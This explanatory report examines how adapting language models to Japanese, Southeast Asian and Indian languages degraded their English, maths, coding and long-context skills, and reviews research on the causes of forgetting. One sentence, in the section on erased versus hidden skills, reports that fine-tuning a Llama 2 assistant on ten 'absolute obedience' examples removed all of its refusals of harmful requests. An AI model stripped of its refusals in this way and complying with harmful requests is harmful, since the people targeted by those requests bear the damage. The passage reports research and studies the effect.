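For Llama 3.1, the team used about 200 billion tokens, with a different collection of English web pages and a large source code dataset, The Stack v2. It first tested different blends on the 8B model. The 8B model's English score then fell by only 0.6 points, and the 70B model's rose by 1.5. The team suspects that preserving English limited the gains in Japanese. The 70B model averaged 59.3 in Japanese, the same as the Llama 3 version, even though the Japanese text was better filtered. The team's explanation is that the blend suited the 8B model, and that a larger model may have needed less protection against forgetting English.

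The 8B model also gives the best evidence of the data's effect, because the team built three versions from the same Llama 3.1 8B. The first lost 4.6 points on JHumanEval. For the second, a month later, the team improved the Japanese text and the code and adjusted the share of each language, and the score rose by 5.5 points, to slightly above the original model's. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* shows that the third, from June 2025, scored 49.1, compared with 32.0 for the base model in the same comparison. The score for arithmetic in Japanese rose from 35.6 to 57.2.

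With the same base model and target language, the measured effect on coding ranged from a small loss to a gain of 17 points. According to Swallow LLM (2025), the third version was trained with a refined form of the recipe for Llama 3.3 Swallow, in which a much larger model had rewritten the code in the training data. The 8B model probably learned to program better from this code, which would hide any loss of its earlier skills, so its result does not show that those skills survived Japanese training intact.

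### Llama 3.3 and the cost in coding

The largest coding loss in points came with one of the strongest base models, Llama 3.3 70B. The team released its version in March 2025, after training it on about 314 billion tokens, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025). The Japanese average rose from 60.1 to 62.9, with gains of 16.2 points on NIILC, 10.4 on summarization and 4.9 on translation into Japanese. Japanese arithmetic fell by 0.8 points, which is well within the noise, but the score on the coding benchmark JHumanEval fell by 14.0.

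In its first attempt, the team trained on code from The Stack v2 after discarding Python programs with errors or poor style, but the model's JHumanEval score still fell by more than 20 points. The team then had Meta's Llama 3.3 assistant rewrite the programs to follow a standard style guide, which reduced the drop to 14 points. In a trial on Llama 3.1 8B, training on the rewritten code raised the JHumanEval score by 5 points and the HumanEval score by 9. The Swallow Project concluded that a strong base model is not enough to preserve a skill if the training data for that skill is poor.

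Post-training recovered more of the loss. Meta's Llama 3.3 assistant again supplied the training data, this time a million programming requests with answers. The developers trained the Swallow model first on these alone, then on a mixture of programming and Japanese conversation. In their own comparison, published by the Swallow Project, this order raised scores on both coding tests by more than 4 points compared with training on everything at once. The model's JHumanEval score rose from 60.4 to 70.0. The original model must have scored about 74.4, so the finished model was still about 4 points behind.

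This model started from a version that Meta had already post-trained, unlike the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models in the first table. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from losing the effects of Meta's post-training, and continued pretraining on text in any language could have caused that. The published scores can't separate this loss from the effect of the Japanese text.

### Gemma 2 and the finished assistants

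The team largely reused the Llama 3.3 recipe for Gemma 2, and the models lost very little English ability. The average English score fell by 1.3 points at 2B and 0.2 at 9B, and rose by 1.0 at 27B. Japanese scores rose by 7.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points respectively. The English average covers ten tests, including mathematics and coding, for which the team had supplied specially prepared data. Gains on those tests could offset a loss of English general knowledge like the one in all four small models above.

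The results are less favourable for post-trained assistants, which are what most people would use. Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) compares the finished Swallow models with Google's own assistants of the same size. In English, the 2B Swallow model scored 43.1 against 48.9 for Google's, and the 9B model scored 61.1 against 64.9. In Japanese, the 2B Swallow model led by 3.2 points and the 9B model by 1.0 point. The 27B Swallow model was better in Japanese but showed no gain in English.

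Forgetting explains only a small part of these English gaps. Google's post-training raised the 2B model's English score from 43.9 to 48.9, while the Swallow team's post-training, which contained no English examples, raised its own version's score from 42.6 to 43.1. The gap comes mainly from this smaller gain, and a project can avoid it by including English examples in post-training, as the team suggests.

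The team's reasons for this approach to post-training are relevant to whether foreign values survived, although none of its tests measured those values. For Llama 3, the team used the chat vector to benefit from Meta's extensive post-training, including the safety measures. For the Gemma 2 models, it trained on answers imitating Google's largest Gemma 2 assistant. In both cases, the developers wanted a good conversational model at an affordable price, and they used a foreign company's model to get it.

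### Size, data and learning rate

In every series with more than one size, the largest model lost the least English ability or gained the most. The Swallow team considers it possible that large models forget less, but two other differences could produce the same pattern.

One is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Fujii and colleagues used the same rate for Llama 2 7B and 13B, and half that rate for 70B. The 7B and 13B models lost almost the same amount despite their difference in size, 5.0 and 4.8 points in the English average and about 14 points each on TriviaQA. Only the 70B model lost clearly less, and its smaller training steps might explain that even if its size made no difference.

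The other difference is how much Japanese the models had left to learn. The larger Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models began with better Japanese and gained less from the training than the smaller ones. They may have forgotten less because they changed less. This explanation doesn't fit Llama 2, which gained about 7 points in Japanese at every size.

Comparisons between series are harder still. On the same nine English tests, the smallest model lost about 6 points in the Llama 2 series but only 0.6 in the Llama 3.1 series. In between, the team doubled the number of tokens, replaced the English text, and added mathematics and code, and Meta improved the base model. The team later trained Llama 3.3 70B at a quarter of the learning rate it had used for Llama 2 70B. It tried three nearby rates and found little difference after 50 billion tokens, but all three were far below the Llama 2 rate.

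The team also added 11,176 Japanese entries to the first models' list of tokens, but stopped doing so from Llama 3 onwards. Llama 3's list already contained more Japanese characters, and so did Gemma 2's, as Google DeepMind's *Institute of Science Tokyo creates powerful Japanese-focused LLM with Gemma 2* notes. Adding tokens is one of the few changes that Fujii and colleagues tested separately. Llama 2 models trained with the extra tokens did about as well on most Japanese tasks as those trained without them, but were 5 to 15% worse at summarization at every size.

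## What did Southeast Asian and Indian adaptations lose?

Each Swallow model adds only Japanese, which has plentiful web text. Developers in Southeast Asia and India often have to cover several languages in one training run, including some with very little text. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from AI Singapore that cover eleven languages, including English and Chinese. The models in *Sailor2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cover fifteen, also including English and Chinese. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* presents a model for ten Indian languages.

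Two other projects each focused on a single language. *Typhoon 2* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) adapted Llama and Qwen models to Thai. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (Joshi, Singla and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, adapted one of the company's small models to Hindi.

| Model | Base model | Continued pretraining | Mix |
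|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training; Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion tokens | 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English, 20% code |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3, 30B and 120B | 150 billion (30B), 33.5 billion (120B) | Southeast Asian languages, English, reasoning, code, translations |
| Sailor2 | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B and 14B, enlarged to 1B, 8B and 20B | 500 billion | 80% Southeast Asian languages, 20% English and Chinese |
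| Typhoon 2 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 7B | a sample from 17 billion Thai tokens, plus English | half Thai, half English |
| Hindi Nemotron | Nemotron-Mini 4B | 400 billion | half Hindi, half English |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | none | post-training only, about a third of it in Indian languages |

### Less text and more tokens per word

Dou and colleagues collected eleven years of web pages. After cleaning, they had 475 billion tokens of Vietnamese and 325 billion of Indonesian, but only 61 billion of Thai and half a billion of Lao. Javanese, with 82 million speakers, has nearly as many speakers as Vietnamese but supplied only 0.3 billion tokens. To balance the languages, they used about a fifth of the Vietnamese text and repeated the Khmer text almost four times.

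When languages share a training budget, giving more to one leaves less for the others, as well as for English. SEA-LION v4.8's developers gave large weights to instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese. Thai had only translations and some medical reasoning, and Filipino had no instruction data. *SEA-LION-v4.8* shows that the 30B model's Thai score did not improve but its Filipino score rose by 6 points, so a language can also benefit from training in others. Some local skills got worse. The model's score for following instructions in Indonesian, which had a large weight, fell from 88.1 to 80.3.

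The base model's token list makes the shortage worse. The SEA-LION team kept NVIDIA's list, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION list did. Ten billion tokens of Tamil therefore contain only about as much text as two billion did with the earlier list.

Adding tokens can itself damage a model. When Sarvam AI added Indian tokens to Mistral's list, the model lost a significant part of its knowledge, and extensive training on example answers did not restore it. Sarvam AI had planned only post-training, and concluded that new tokens also need further pretraining. The first Swallow models learned their new tokens during continued pretraining and suffered little damage. Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem because their base model already had a list of about 256,000 tokens and used 1.7 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 2.64 for Llama.

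Many Indian users also write Hindi in Latin letters or switch to English in mid-sentence. Sarvam AI converted a quarter of its translated prompts to Latin letters and another quarter to a mix with English. One Bengali prompt asks for a computer program and leaves "widget", "absolute bounds" and "calculate" in English. A model with damaged English could misread these words, which define the task. Losing English can therefore make the local product worse even for people who never write a whole English sentence. None of the scores below measures this effect directly.

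Thai developers worried about the opposite problem, a model mixing other languages into its Thai answers. Pipatanakul and colleagues counted the answers that were mostly Thai and contained no foreign characters. With answers sampled more randomly than usual, 11% of those from Meta's 8B assistant met both criteria, compared with 98% of those from Typhoon 2.

### SEA-LION v3 from data mix to finished model

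The Llama version of SEA-LION v3 shows how English skill can fall and recover within one project, because Ng and colleagues published scores for almost every stage. They chose their mix of English, code and local languages after a series of trials with 10 billion tokens each. Then they trained Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 200 billion tokens.

The English average in the next table covers six tests: exam questions, two kinds of reasoning, graduate-level science, hard mathematics and following instructions. Scores look low because random guessing earns roughly zero on the multiple-choice tests. None of the six tests measures coding, although a fifth of the training text was code.

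| Stage | English average | Hard mathematics | Following English instructions | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 27.9 | 17.5 | 77.0 | 15.4 |
| After continued pretraining | 16.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | not comparable |
| After 9.5 million mainly English examples | 24.5 | 19.3 | 62.9 | 27.5 |
| After 7.3 million mainly local examples | 27.8 | 19.6 | 78.8 | 44.8 |
| After merging the project's own versions | 27.5 | 19.8 | 76.2 | 46.6 |
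| After merging in other Llama assistants | 30.0 | 19.9 | 82.6 | 35.4 |
| After preference training | 30.6 | 26.6 | 75.8 | 26.4 |
| Finished model | 30.4 | 22.6 | 80.4 | 43.6 |

Ng and colleagues compared the second row with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which averages 13.9. English improved on that comparison, and they concluded that the 25% share of English had limited forgetting. But training had started from the assistant, and the new average was 11.3 points below the assistant's. A 60-point drop in instruction following accounts for about 10 of those points. Mathematics fell by 7.6 points, science by 3.1 and exam questions by 1.8. The two rows come from separate tables, and a different prompt format may have exaggerated the drop, but the developers agree that continued pretraining weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

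The next two stages reversed most of the loss. The first used questions and answers about reasoning, mathematics and code, almost all in English, and raised mathematics performance above its original level. The second used 5 million examples in Southeast Asian languages, written by Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and about 2 million in English. The model then followed English instructions as well as Meta's assistant did. As with the last Swallow version of Llama 3.1 8B, these gains don't show that the old skill had survived.

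The team then merged in three other assistants descended from Llama 3, including Meta's original, to counter the remaining forgetting. This raised the English score by 2.5 points but lowered the Tamil score by 11. Preference training lowered Tamil by another 9 points. The final merge brought Tamil back up to 43.6, which is surprising because each of the three models the developers list for that merge had scored lower on its own.

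The finished model beats Meta's assistant on five of the six English tests and scores 0.2 points lower on the sixth. To reach those scores, its developers trained it on millions of English examples and repeatedly mixed in Meta's own weights, which may also have restored some of Meta's value defaults.

Newer SEA-LION models have no comparable record. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore trained the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 on about 500 billion tokens but had not published a technical report on it by early 2026. The report on v4.8 gives no English scores, though it shows the 120B model improving from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese and from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil. The team again merged NVIDIA's own assistants into the finished models, so even testing them in English would not isolate the loss caused by the local training.

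### How much English text protects English

Ng and colleagues also ran the six English tests on the Gemma version of SEA-LION, on Sailor2 and on the pretrained models from which the two were adapted. All scores in the next table are from before post-training.

| English test | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Sailor2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 34.5 | 32.8 | 37.4 | 25.7 |
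| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 34.1 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 27.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH, level 5) | 13.1 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 7.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 20.4 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 22.0 |
| Long reasoning problems (MuSR) | 14.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Average | 21.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 17.7 |

SEA-LION's average rose only because the model got better at following instructions. Over the other five tests it fell by 0.4 points, with the clearest loss in mathematics. (The description of the set-up names the pretrained Gemma 2 as the starting point, but a later passage implies that both versions began as assistants. If so, the true loss in following instructions was large here too.)

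Sailor2 lost 7.3 points on average and almost 12 in both exam questions and mathematics. The testers were developers of a rival model, so the result would be worth replicating, but they gave all four models the same tests. The local gains were also small on their benchmark, where Sailor2 scored 1.6 points above Qwen2.5 in Indonesian, about the same in Thai and 4.8 points lower in Vietnamese. Dou and colleagues report much better results from their own evaluation, in which the 20B version matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in Southeast Asian languages.

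The loss of English is striking because Dou and colleagues had tried to prevent it. They added layers to Qwen2.5 before training, to store the new languages while leaving the old knowledge in place. (The Hindi model Nanda, built from Llama 3, also has added layers.) They also replayed about 51 billion tokens of English and 50 billion of Chinese in the main stage of training.

SEA-LION's training text contained almost the same amount of English as Sailor2's, about 50 billion tokens, so the amount of English can't explain why Sailor2 lost so much more. Sailor2 had nearly four times as much local text, which reduced English to about a tenth of the mix, and its highest learning rate was ten times SEA-LION's. Sailor2's developers also left out code to protect performance in the local languages, whereas SEA-LION's training text included 40 billion tokens of it. Any of these differences could be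 responsible.

For the Hindi model, half of the 400 billion tokens were English. Joshi and colleagues also had an advantage over most localization projects, because they worked for the base model's maker and could replay text from the original training collection. English scores still fell on five of six tests:

| English test | Nemotron-Mini 4B | Hindi Nemotron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 58.6 | 56.4 |
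| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| What happens next in a scene (HellaSwag) | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| Summarizing news (XL-Sum) | 29.6 | 29.7 |

The average loss was about 2 points, compared with a gain of 12 points on exam questions in Hindi. These tests include no mathematics or coding. With the same English post-training, the Hindi version did slightly better than the original on English questions about India, scoring 4.02 out of 5 compared with 3.89. On the same questions in Hindi, the score rose from 2.66 to 4.12.

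### Mathematics and code in finished assistants

Typhoon 2's developers tested their continued pretraining only on Thai exams, so its effect on English is unknown. They did compare their finished assistants with those of Meta and Alibaba in English:

| English test | Llama 3.1 8B | Typhoon 2 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Typhoon 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 62.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.0 | 49.0 | 73.4 | 66.4 |
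| Coding (HumanEval) | 67.7 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 66.9 | 63.0 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 73.3 |

Some coding scores rose and others fell, and the differences on HumanEval amount to two or three problems. The clearest loss is in competition mathematics for the Qwen version. The same model rose from 17.4 to 55.4 on MATH problems translated into Thai, a trade-off that suits a Thai school better than an engineer who works in English.

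An earlier version of the 8B model did much worse. Pipatanakul and colleagues first gave it only general examples in Thai and English, and it scored 39.1 on GSM8K and 16.3 on MATH. They then added about 250,000 coding examples and 200,000 mathematics problems, nearly all in English. GSM8K rose to 81.0, MATH to 49.0, and HumanEval from 49.7 to 63.7. Instruction following also improved slightly. A team that skipped this step might have blamed the Thai training for a weakness that came from its choice of examples.

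Sarvam-M has the best record on English tests of the group. Sarvam AI did no continued pretraining. It collected 3.7 million prompts, had other models answer them, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, instructions, code and translation. Sarvam-M scored 81 on MATH, compared with 69 for Mistral Small, and 88 on HumanEval, compared with 86. Its scores on the general-knowledge tests MMLU and TriviaQA were each about one point lower than Mistral Small's. On arithmetic problems in Indian languages written in Latin letters, the score rose from 44 to 82.

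The comparison favours Sarvam-M, because it wrote a reasoning trace before each answer and Mistral Small did not. A trace helps with mathematics and code, so it could hide a loss in either. It helps less with recalling facts, where Sarvam-M scored lower. According to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, Sarvam-M was built from Mistral's pretrained version, but the Mistral model in the comparison follows instructions so well that it is probably the finished assistant. Sarvam AI has since withdrawn Sarvam-M and directs users to Sarvam-105B, one of the models it trained from scratch.

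Sarvam AI changed some of the model's leanings during the same training. A language model flagged about 0.5% of the example answers for political or cultural bias. In one example, the question was what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 American midterm elections, and the answer contained a statement of China's policy of non-interference in other countries, probably because a Chinese model had written it. The team replaced such answers and rewrote about 5% of the examples to suit Indian life. The model kept its English skills, but the team did not train a version without these changes for comparison, so any capability loss they caused is unknown.

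The Typhoon team did part of this work outside its main model, building a separate small classifier to flag harmful text on subjects that are sensitive in Thailand, such as the monarchy. Because this kind of filter doesn't change the main model's weights, it leaves both the model's skills and its value defaults as they were.

### Long documents

Two of the projects damaged a skill that ordinary English benchmarks don't measure. Dou and colleagues trained Sailor2 on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, although Qwen2.5 can handle far more. They then used RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, the score fell from 78.6 for Qwen2.5 7B to 9.6 for Sailor2 8B. Training on another 4 billion tokens, in long sequences, raised it to 54.6. The 20B model recovered more fully, from 46.6 to 79.5, compared with 85.1 for its base model.

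Typhoon 2's Llama versions can find a sentence in texts of up to about 90,000 tokens, down from the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 supports. The Qwen version kept the full 128,000. Training on short texts in any language could cause this kind of loss, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training on Thai or Indonesian in particular. A ministry that wants to summarize long reports would still notice the loss.

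### Local training, size and the base model's strength

Models with more local training tended to lose more in English, but only loosely. The Gemma version of SEA-LION was trained on about 110 billion local tokens and lost little, the Hindi model on about 200 billion and lost around 2 points, and Sailor2 on 400 billion and lost 7. However, the Hindi figure comes from different tests, and the three models also differed in learning rate and in the share of English in their training data. The Hindi model's highest learning rate was twice Sailor2's, which suggests that a high learning rate alone did not cause Sailor2's loss.

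The three Sailor2 models allow a fairer test of the effect of size because they were trained on the same text. On RULER at 4,000 tokens, the smallest lost 8.5 points, the middle one 17.3 and the largest none. At 32,000 tokens, the largest kept more than half of its base model's score, the middle one an eighth and the smallest almost nothing. The largest model held up best, as in the Swallow series, but the order of the other two depends on the length of the text. The middle model had the smallest proportion of new layers, which may have left it less protected against these losses.

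Every project that used continued pretraining included English data, so these models can't show what happens without replay. Typhoon 2's experiment with mathematics and code comes closest, but it concerns post-training. Sailor2 and the Hindi model show that even large amounts of replay can fail to prevent a loss.

Changes in mathematics scores track the base model's initial strength more closely than its size. On the hardest MATH problems, continued pretraining lowered the scores of SEA-LION's two base models from 17.5 and 13.1 to 9.9 each, and that of Sailor2's base model from 18.9 to 7.0. The stronger the model was at the start, the more it lost. (The two final SEA-LION scores agree to two decimals, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) Typhoon 2 follows the same pattern on the full set of MATH problems. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B gained a point over its base model's 48.0,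 while the one built on Qwen2.5 7B lost 7 from its base model's 73.4. The 70B version scored 64.9, below the 73.5 of Meta's Llama 3.3 assistant, even though the team had merged that assistant into it.

Six comparisons are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible. Further training moves a skill towards the level that the new data can support, and a national project's mathematics data may be worse than what Alibaba or Meta used. If so, the same examples would improve a weak base model and make a strong one worse. This would also fit the coding loss in the Llama 3.3 version of Swallow.

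## Why does training on a new language damage old skills?

The declines in English, mathematics and code in these projects were unintended side effects of how training works. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. (A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39.) If the text is Thai, only the loss on Thai counts, so training changes weights that also support English or Python even if this makes the model worse at them.

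Shared weights also make localization worthwhile. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) treats help and harm between tasks as two results of sharing weights. A model that kept each language in separate weights would never lose English skills when trained on Japanese, but it couldn't use what it had learned about arithmetic in English to solve a problem in Japanese.

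### When a training step raises the old loss

For each weight, the software calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight increased. The list of these rates is the gradient. The software then updates each weight by subtracting its rate multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose a model has only two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is (−5, 3) for the new Thai text and (4, 2) for the old English text. Training on Thai moves the first weight up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.03. The two losses change as follows:

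- Thai: −5 × 0.05 + 3 × (−0.03) = −0.34
- English: 4 × 0.05 + 2 × (−0.03) = +0.14

The model has got better at Thai and worse at English. In general, the change in the old loss is roughly −η(**g**_old · **g**_new), where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Here that sum is 4 × (−5) + 2 × 3 = −14. When the sum is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the old loss rises. If the English gradient were (−4, 2), the sum would be +26, and training on Thai would lower the English loss by about 0.26.

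The formula is accurate only for small steps. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) gives the error as a remainder that grows with the square of the learning rate. This remainder matters for a well-trained model because, near the lowest point of its English loss, the English gradient is almost zero. The formula then predicts hardly any damage, but a large enough move in almost any direction still raises the loss. Consistent with this, *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small English models forgot more at higher learning rates, even when they all reached the same loss on Spanish. That strengthens the suspicion that learning rates explain some of the differences between the Swallow models, and between Sailor2 and SEA-LION.

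In the two-weight example, the first weight does all the damage and the second slightly helps English. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, sorted every weight in five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models this way and found that typically 50 to 75% were harmful. They trained each model on exam questions it had got wrong, then checked which of its earlier correct answers it had lost. On one set of questions, the 7B Qwen model lost 36% of the answers whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the training questions, but under 1% of the answers whose gradients opposed them least. Models lost more of the strongly opposed answers in all 20 combinations of model and exam, though in one the difference was tiny.

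Those exams tested new knowledge. The evidence on new languages is older or concerns another kind of model. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found that gradients from two different languages are less similar than gradients from the same language, and that this conflict correlates with a model's performance in each language. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that gradients from new and old languages opposed each other in Whisper, a speech-recognition model, even after ordinary training on the new languages had finished.

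### Tokens missing from the new text

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the damage to the last part of the network, which stores a row of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token in the model's vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model compares its internal state with each row, and a closer match gives that token a higher probability. When the correct token is Korean, training pulls its row towards the current state and pushes every other row slightly away. If a token never occurs in the Korean training text, as may happen with an English word or a programming symbol, its row is only ever pushed away.

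These pushes are tiny, but the usual training algorithm, Adam, magnifies them. It divides each weight's gradient by that weight's typical gradient size. A weight whose gradient is always 0.000001 therefore takes nearly full-sized steps in one direction, and over thousands of steps it moves about as far as a weight whose gradient is always 0.001.

To find where the damage occurs, Han and colleagues trained small models on 40 million tokens of Korean with no English, then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code. The table shows how much freezing each group reduced forgetting and, in brackets, how much it changed the model's learning of Korean. The "body" is everything between the input and output embeddings, and its column shows the result for whichever part of it reduced forgetting most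 when frozen.

| Model | Output embeddings with the smallest gradients | Part of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31% (+5%) | 56% (−41%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% (+4%) | 27% (−36%) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37% (0%) | 57% (−14%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31% (+2%) | 37% (−9%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 34% (+2%) | 44% (−24%) |

In four of the five models, freezing part of the body prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. But freezing the output embeddings did not hurt Korean performance. In the body, the weight changes that damaged English also helped the models learn Korean.

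The researchers' remedy is to raise a small constant that Adam adds to its divisor, for the output embeddings only, so that tiny gradients produce only tiny updates. They tried it in eight settings, with models from 160M to 12B weights. In the seven where training was stable, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. For the Qwen model, the rise in loss shrank from 0.63 to 0.20, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by 18% instead of 47%. The range slightly overstates the benefit, because it includes Pythia 410M at 43.8%, the average of three runs. The average over six runs was 32.7%.

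A developer can estimate the risk in advance by measuring how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new text. For Pythia 410M, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. The loss on old text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean, although a higher learning rate exaggerated the Korean figure. The share can rank new datasets by risk for the same base model, but it does not predict how much the loss will rise.

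Most national projects include English in their training text, so common English tokens keep appearing and this mechanism probably explains less of their models' loss of English ability. Programming symbols are more vulnerable to it. In the Swallow team's trials with Japanese text alone, coding scores always fell, which fits this explanation, but Han and colleagues did not test those models.

### The middle layers

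In *Specializing without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) looked for the layers where the damage occurs. They trained Google's gemma-3-4b on 32 languages from five families, including English, and its average score in reading comprehension fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. They then moved groups of its 34 layers back towards their original weights and left the rest as trained. Restoring the middle 19 layers in this way regained 7.7 of the 9.7 points lost. Restoring a block of only six of those layers regained 5.9 points.

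Translation depended on different layers. Restoring the six layers that best repaired comprehension lowered the translation score by 3.5 points out of 100. Restoring six late layers lowered it by 18.5 points but barely affected comprehension. The middle layers may hold useful new learning for one skill even if they hold most of the damage to another.

The model's loss on English web text improved slightly, but its English comprehension fell from 81.3% to 67.4%, so a low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that a model can still answer questions about it. Restoring the six middle layers raised comprehension to 75.4%.

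The two studies appear to disagree about where the damage is and whether it can be repaired afterwards. Han and colleagues edited the output embeddings after training and reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They argue that the rest of the network had already adjusted to the altered embeddings, so correcting the embeddings alone no longer helped. Ahuja and Blevins reversed most of the comprehension loss after training, but they restored layers rather than output embeddings.

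Much of the disagreement about where the damage occurs may come from the training text. Gemma's training text included English and 31 other languages, so fewer of the tokens it already knew went unused. Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models already knew. Freezing the output embeddings removed under 3% of the forgetting, while freezing a large part of the body removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other. One study also measured loss and the other comprehension, which can move in opposite directions, as they did in Gemma's English results. Applying both methods to one model would show how much disagreement remains.

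### Healthy loss, missing skill

A model can also lose in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B on Basque, once with English as a fifth of the text and once with no English. They tested in-context learning with tasks that don't depend on a particular language. For example, a prompt might show several lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a new list for the model to do the same with.

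The table includes three more runs. Perplexity is the loss expressed as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training | Basque perplexity | Basque questions, % correct | Patterns, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque and English | 3.4 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque only | 3.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| English in the first tenth only | 3.1 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
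| Basque only, weights averaged over time | 3.0 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.7 | 28.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on Basque learned the language about as well as the model also trained on English, judging by perplexity. But its accuracy on Basque questions barely improved and was not much above the 25.6% expected from guessing. Its pattern score fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then partly recovered. After 1,000 steps, its weights had moved 15 times as far from their starting point as the other model's.

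Elhady and colleagues conclude that the sudden switch of language caused a large early shift in the weights, which damaged in-context learning and kept the model from using its new Basque on tests. Two of the extra runs support this conclusion. One showed that English was needed only at the start, and the other that averaging the weights over time, which limits how far they move, worked about as well with no English at all. The LoRA run fits less well. It preserved most of the pattern score and reached a similar perplexity, but the model was no better at Basque questions, so keeping in-context learning is evidently not enough by itself.

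The damage also depends on the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque text fairly well, leaving out English lowered both scores by less than a point.

### Erased or only hard to reach

A model that fails a test after localization may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but not use it in response to that prompt. An ordinary before-and-after test doesn't show which has happened. A skill the model still has should take much less training to restore than one it has lost.

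Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model that stops answering questions correctly has lost the underlying facts. They taught a small model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested the copies on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and was still 96% for a copy taken at the end of training. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

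Refusals behaved similarly. Training a Llama 2 assistant on ten examples of absolute obedience cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusal restored the rate to about 99%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) explains how facts can become hidden. New facts that resemble each other push the model's internal states in a common direction, towards the new answers. Old facts shift too, but they keep their positions relative to one another. The researchers trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it failed to recall many old ones, then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction did nothing. Removing the strongest direction did not reverse a slower erosion of individual facts, which was real loss.

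Training on a new language could cause a similar shared shift, since all text in that language favours the same set of tokens, but Palit and colleagues tested only facts. The Korean experiments suggest that damage from a new language may be harder to repair. Han and colleagues also found a dominant shared direction in the output embeddings of unused tokens, but removing it after training restored almost nothing.

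Some forgetting is unavoidable if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and then taught it Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when they penalized changes to its English predictions. A model of the same size trained on just 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish while forgetting little English. They also found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss, which somewhat supports the idea that size protected the largest Swallow models.

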